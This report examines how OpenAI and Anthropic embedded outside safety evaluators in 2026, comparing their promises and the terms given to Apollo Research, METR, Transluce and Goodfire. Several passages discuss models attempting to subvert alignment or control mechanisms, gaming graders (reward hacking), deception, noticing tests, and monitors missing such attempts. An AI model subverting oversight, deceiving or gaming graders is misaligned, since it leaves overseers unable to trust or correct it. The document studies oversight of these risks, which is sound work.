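Potential evaluators soon pointed out that the promises left much open. By 18 September, outside experts had published a letter, backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, setting out conditions for embedding evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Apollo Research, which would later assess OpenAI, welcomed the pledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September. But it warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight in decisions.

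Apollo wrote that companies had committed to employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, although OpenAI had already published its narrower description of the promise.

How evaluators were funded was another difficulty. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic had chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and would pay for the work itself, though it admitted that pooled or government funding would be better. Constantin puts Anthropic's payments to Accenture at $1 billion or more over five years. A firm with that much at stake has a clear reason to avoid conclusions its client would hate. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns more generally, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. This can happen if the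 public takes the presence of an evaluator as proof that a company is safe.

### The White House Accord

OpenAI and Anthropic also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 9 October, Noovo Info reported that the heads of the big AI companies had adopted a non-binding code of conduct, which is probably the same agreement, with the approval of Donald Trump, who opposes mandatory rules.

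If Anthropic's summary is fair, the clause requires very little of OpenAI. A company can partner with an evaluator by giving it a model to test for a week before launch, and OpenAI had been doing something like that with METR and Apollo since GPT-5. It could probably have kept this pledge without having outside evaluators work in its offices.

The accord's advantage is that it covers more than one company, so a company that keeps evaluators out can no longer claim that its competitors do the same. However, a company can still satisfy the pledge with a much weaker arrangement than its competitors have.

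### The statement of 9 October

On 9 October, while defending the firings, OpenAI confirmed that it would bring in outside observers to monitor how it develops new models and manages their risks. Noovo Info reports that the company was finalising agreements with its partners and expected to make an announcement "dans les prochaines semaines" (in the coming weeks).

The researchers had published their letter the day before. Their fear that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR was reasonable. The company had tied part of the alleged misconduct to an outside evaluation group, so it could easily have announced that it was suspending all talks with evaluators until it had reviewed its security, and many readers would have thought this prudent.

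By confirming the plan, OpenAI made that excuse much harder to use. It also told METR and other possible partners, whose main contact had just lost his job, that negotiations were continuing. The company kept to its timetable fairly well, announcing its first four assessors a little over five weeks later.

But the researchers had also feared that auditors would get much less access. OpenAI's 9 October promise to take in observers did not address this concern, because an observer might have access to the whole building or only to a single supervised computer. OpenAI could keep that promise in full and still break the one Altman had made on 12 September.

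### The promises compared

"Unsaid" in this table marks a point on which the company's wording, or the press account of it, gives no term.

| Promise | Scope | Duration | Access to staff | Right to publish | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 September | Safety practices, incidents, models and training | Permanent | Implied by "employee-like" | Yes, without editorial control | Unsaid; Amodei wants governments to bind other companies |
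| Altman, 12 September | Internal systems; details unsaid | Unsaid | Implied by "employee-like" | Yes; exceptions unsaid | Unsaid |
| OpenAI, 22 September | Four areas, including safety cases and safeguards | Unsaid | Unsaid; office access possible | After time for fixes; OpenAI may request redactions | Unsaid |
| White House Accord | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Probably non-binding |
| OpenAI, 9 October | Development of new models and risk management | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid |

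Access to staff is the most serious gap. Neither chief executive's promise mentions it except through the word "employee-like". An evaluator who can read every file but cannot ask an engineer which files matter may spend months on the wrong ones.

### What an unenforceable promise is evidence of

Nobody could have sued OpenAI for giving evaluators less than Altman had offered, because his post on X was not a contract. California's SB 53 did not make the offer binding either, because OpenAI's published safety framework does not require it to bring in outsiders and the post did not amend that framework. Constantin notes that European law has required developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing since August 2025. That requirement does not give METR a right to work on site at OpenAI.

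Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the danger of relying on companies to regulate themselves. This argument is especially persuasive when applied to outside evaluators, because the company that invites them also decides what they may see and employs the people they need to talk to. However, OpenAI did later sign agreements, so its promises were not worthless, even without enforcement.

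A promise is evidence of a company's intentions only if insincere companies are less likely to make it. Suppose that 50 of 100 AI companies intend to give evaluators full access and 50 do not. All 50 sincere companies post a general promise on X, and so do 40 of the others, because posting has no immediate consequences for them. The chance that a company making this promise means it is then 56 per cent (50 out of 90), only slightly above the initial 50 per cent. If the promise names a partner and a date, perhaps only 10 of the insincere companies would risk making it, and the chance rises to 83 per cent (50 out of 60).

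By this standard, Altman's post was weak evidence of what evaluators would get. It was specific about equipment, which is cheap to provide and easy to check, but much vaguer about information. He also made the promise on the same day Anthropic made its own, probably before anyone at OpenAI had worked out the security and legal terms. He may well have meant it and learned only later how much of it his colleagues objected to. The statement of 9 October was less ambitious but better evidence that something would happen, because OpenAI gave a rough date and had just passed up a convenient excuse to withdraw.

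Critics can hold a company to a promise even if it is unenforceable, but a company that has made several promises can choose which one to be judged by. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that when OpenAI announced its assessors in November, it presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September.

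## The November agreements with four outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company as embedded assessors. Apollo Research and METR had tested OpenAI's models before. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. The assessors got materials that outsiders seldom see, but accepted limits that critics, and later one of the assessors, considered too tight.

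Apollo Research had explained in September why it wanted to work inside AI companies. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outside groups often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks appear while a company is using a model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it runs a model. Models may also notice that someone is testing them. Apollo concluded that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, which the November agreements did not provide.

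### What each group is assessing

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December. METR's assignment covers a single training run, and Goodfire's collaboration is ongoing. The table draws on these announcements and on the parts of OpenAI's own announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, and reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend.

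| Assessor | Subject | Materials | Planned publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
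| Goodfire | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs | The internal activity of models | Lessons as the work proceeds |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | A report on released models only |

OpenAI divided Apollo's subject into four claims for the team to check:

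- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detectability. Suppose models made ten separate attempts at subversion in a year, and OpenAI's monitors had a 10 per cent chance of catching each one. The chance of missing all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so an empty incident log would be poor evidence of good behaviour. If the monitors had an 80 per cent chance of catching each attempt, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Apollo therefore has to assess the monitors before it can conclude much from an empty log. That may be difficult now that OpenAI's newest models write down less of their reasoning.

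Apollo already knows the subject well. In earlier joint work with OpenAI, it found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for, which bears directly on the claim about training. But Apollo has also helped stress-test OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming, so it is not fully independent of the work it is reviewing.

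METR has more freedom. It can set its own priorities, decide what to search for in the records and design experiments to bring out bad behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. But OpenAI has limited this work to one run, the largest. That is a sensible choice, because a failure there would probably matter most. Still, OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face incident mainly on a research prototype, and an equally troublesome prototype today could come from a run that METR has no right to examine. OpenAI and METR also reached a preliminary agreement on a separate test of OpenAI's monitors, following a similar exercise earlier in the autumn.

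Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. OpenAI wrote that Goodfire's work would mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers, who would use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A refusal is some evidence of independence, though the chance of another offer gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The project may still be very valuable for safety, because a reliable way of inspecting a model's internal activity is one of the few things that could end the reliance on readable reasoning that worried the fired researchers.

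Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's internal tests work. If a test for deception misses most deception, every safety report that relies on it is too optimistic, and an outsider who sees only the scores can't tell. Reading the models' raw chains of thought should help Transluce find deception that the tests miss.

OpenAI gave Transluce at least one model that it uses only internally, but the agreement forbids Transluce from publishing results about such models. If Transluce found an internal model behaving like the prototype in the Hugging Face incident this winter, it could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee, but not the public.

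### How an assessment works

An assessment begins with an agreement on what the assessor needs. OpenAI wrote that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the needs of each evaluation. These can include source code, training data and discussions with the engineers responsible. Transluce can ask for more during its assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This is a good rule because any refusal of a reasonable request will at least be public.

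The assessors work in a secure environment at OpenAI. For Transluce, OpenAI supplies the devices, computing power and a temporary workspace, and the team may run some of its own tools and tests on the models. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to screen people who will work with its unreleased models, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a well-informed critic. For instance, if Transluce hired Korbak, OpenAI could reject him on confidentiality grounds.

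Apollo's terms include a list of employees OpenAI has approved to talk to the team. NPR reports that if someone who isn't on the list approaches an assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

This rule helps the people on the list, who no longer have to guess whether talking to an evaluator could get them fired, as Korbak says happened to him. For everyone else, the rule makes a confidential conversation impossible. An employee who is worried about a model and afraid of their manager is unlikely to approach an assessor who must tell the company first.

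Apollo cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it ("attests" to it). If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. OpenAI has a fair argument for some rule of this kind, because employees can be wrong about matters outside their own work, and publishing a rumour in a report can make it look like an established fact.

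OpenAI sees reports before publication and may ask for confidential information to be removed. Under Apollo's agreement, this can include the evidence behind its conclusions, but OpenAI cannot ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. That limit is useful but hard to apply, since the most damaging evidence about a training method will often also describe the method. Both Transluce and Apollo may explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

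**Disputes.** A disagreement about access or redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete report, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. This makes the committee a little less dependent on management for information.

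OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period usually stops a person from moving between two organisations for a set time, so that nobody softens a report in the hope of being hired by the company it describes. This is a realistic concern in such a small field. Balesni, for example, had worked at Apollo before OpenAI. Payment raises the same concern, which Transluce addressed by doing the pilot unpaid.

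The protocols also set periods for responsible disclosure, which allow time for repairs. OpenAI had already asked for that time in September, according to Constantin.

### From a conversation to a published report

A hypothetical case shows how these rules work together. An Apollo assessor is checking the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Over lunch, an engineer on the approved list mentions that in October his team switched off the monitor on its coding agents for nine days because it was slowing them down. If he is right, nobody knows what the agents did during that time, and the claim rests on incomplete records.

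The assessor can't publish this on the engineer's word, so she first looks for her own evidence. If she has access to that team's monitoring records, she may find that they stop on 6 October and resume on the 15th. She would then have established the gap independently and would need no attestation. OpenAI can still ask her to remove the project's name and any detail of how the monitor works. It can't have the finding removed just because it is embarrassing, so readers will learn that the monitor was off for nine days.

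Perhaps those records are outside her agreed scope, and OpenAI refuses to show them to her. She then asks the company to attest to what the engineer told her. OpenAI checks, finds he was right, and confirms it. The report can now include the gap, and readers may trust that finding more because the company has admitted it.

OpenAI might also refuse to confirm a statement relevant to internal use. The assessor can then report the refusal and write that she therefore cannot say whether monitoring was complete. Readers will not know whether the statement concerned nine days or nine minutes, but the refusal is still informative if it is unusual. If OpenAI confirmed 19 of 20 statements, most readers would suspect that the last one was bad. If it refused 15 of 20, they could infer little about any particular statement but would learn a lot about the company's attitude to the assessment.

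The engineer takes a risk in both versions where she asks for attestation. Only six people may know about the nine days, so OpenAI can infer from her request that one of them has been talking. He was allowed to talk to her, but his manager may still be unhappy with him.

Now suppose he was not on the approved list. The assessor has to stop him before he gets to the point, then contact OpenAI. He says it was nothing important and goes back to his desk. Her report contains no redaction and no refused attestation, because she never learned there was anything to report. Apollo has the right to describe its conditions, so it can warn readers that such conversations may not have happened, but it can't tell them what it would have learned.

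### Altman's promise and Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, which largely settles whether OpenAI had kept Altman's September promise. As a signatory, Transluce had good reason to describe the agreement favourably. It published the statement three days before OpenAI's own announcement, so OpenAI is unlikely to have been surprised by the headlines.

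Anthropic had announced access for METR on 15 October. In September it had pledged to tie evaluators' access to what its own risk-assessment teams have, whereas OpenAI grants the access each evaluation needs. An outside evaluator who wants another document from OpenAI therefore has to persuade the company that it is necessary, which is difficult without having read it.

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR reports that the findings worried people in the field, some of whom called for new regulation. The assessment shows that an outside group could publish something alarming about Anthropic less than two months after the company's pledge, though one report can't show that Anthropic honours the pledge in every respect. METR is now well placed to compare the two companies, since it has worked with both.

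Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who in her experience "tell you what you're missing". She also objected that none of the groups could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

The complaint about Slack has merit because messages may show what a formal record of a decision leaves out, such as that two engineers objected and someone overruled them because of a launch date. Such messages would be especially useful for judging whether staff follow a safety case. OpenAI has reasons to be careful, since the same channels presumably contain trade secrets and personal matters. It could give assessors access to only the channels that concern the model they are studying, which would meet much of her objection at a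 lower risk.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad wrote that the company was opening "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Both statements are probably true, but neither explains the lack of Slack access. The point about standards is also weaker than it looks, mainly because OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to know what its own chief executive had promised. Apollo had also published principles for embedded evaluations in September, and Transluce will document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

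Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. A company that planned to drop outside evaluators after one round of good publicity would have little reason to agree to this.

Korbak was less patient, writing on X that embedded auditing achieves its aims only if auditors really have employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He thought OpenAI had made it clear that Altman's post was "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak has a personal grievance against OpenAI, but as METR's former contact at the company he knows better than most people what outside investigators need. He is right that the agreements define specific jobs, although METR's is a little less specific because it can choose what it investigates.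 Goodfire's service to OpenAI's researchers fits his description almost exactly.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI meant to abandon the promise. Altman may have promised more than his colleagues could deliver by November, and the company may still intend to keep it. Korbak's reading would be much more convincing if the 2027 assessments came with the same restrictions. OpenAI could weaken that reading before then by saying which parts of employee-like access it still plans to grant, and when.

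Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners for valuable investigations, but he insisted that the result did not meet Altman's commitment. He hoped the pilot would lead to the full version. His seems the fairest of the three judgments. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI had not agreed before November to give any outsider access to the training records of its largest reinforcement learning run, and it would be wrong to treat the new access as worthless because Altman had offered more.

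The assessors' right to explain the limits of their assessments is also part of the answer to all three critics. Apollo Research called these rights "meta-transparency" and considered them an essential part of its agreement. They make it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow assessment as a broad one, because the assessor can correct the impression. They do not broaden the assessment itself, so although it is better for an assessor to list the questions it could not answer than to hide them, those questions remain open.

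### Apollo's complaint in December

Apollo used its freedom to speak before it had published either of its reports. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). Now it was saying that OpenAI would not provide even what those terms had seemed to offer.

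Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that the company was disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on-going".

Given the word "initial", both men could be telling the truth. OpenAI may have planned to begin with part of one model's training and widen the access later, while Apollo's staff took the first offer as final. But OpenAI's November announcement had listed several kinds of material for the first stage, with models and checkpoints in the plural. If Meinke described the offer correctly, it was narrower than what OpenAI had announced for even that stage. In his quoted reply, Chen does not specify what Apollo would get or when.

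A scope that narrow would ruin most of the assessment. Access to part of one model's training could help Apollo assess the claim about training incentives, but even if Apollo found no problem there, another part of the same training could have rewarded subversion. The access would barely help Apollo assess whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, because the evidence for that comes from records of OpenAI's staff using them. Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo that Faisal quotes, writing that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Von Arx founded Nightingale, so the memo is a more detailed argument from the same critic rather than an independent opinion.

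Chen's irritation is understandable, as few negotiators like to read about their talks on social media, but Apollo has little other leverage. It can't compel OpenAI to hand over records, and if it leaves, it loses the access it has. It can only complain to OpenAI's executives in private or tell the public. A company that treats public complaints as bad faith will, over time, discourage assessors from using their contractual right to explain their limits.

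OpenAI also has more at stake than this one pilot. Faisal reports that the company has opposed publicly led oversight, saying the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and has argued that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations like Apollo. Legislators considering that argument will probably notice if OpenAI and an assessor it hosts can't agree on what the assessor may look at.

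The talks were continuing on 5 December. Transluce's six weeks had just begun and will end in about mid-January. OpenAI then has to review the report for redactions. If Apollo's four months run from the announcement, they will end in mid-March.
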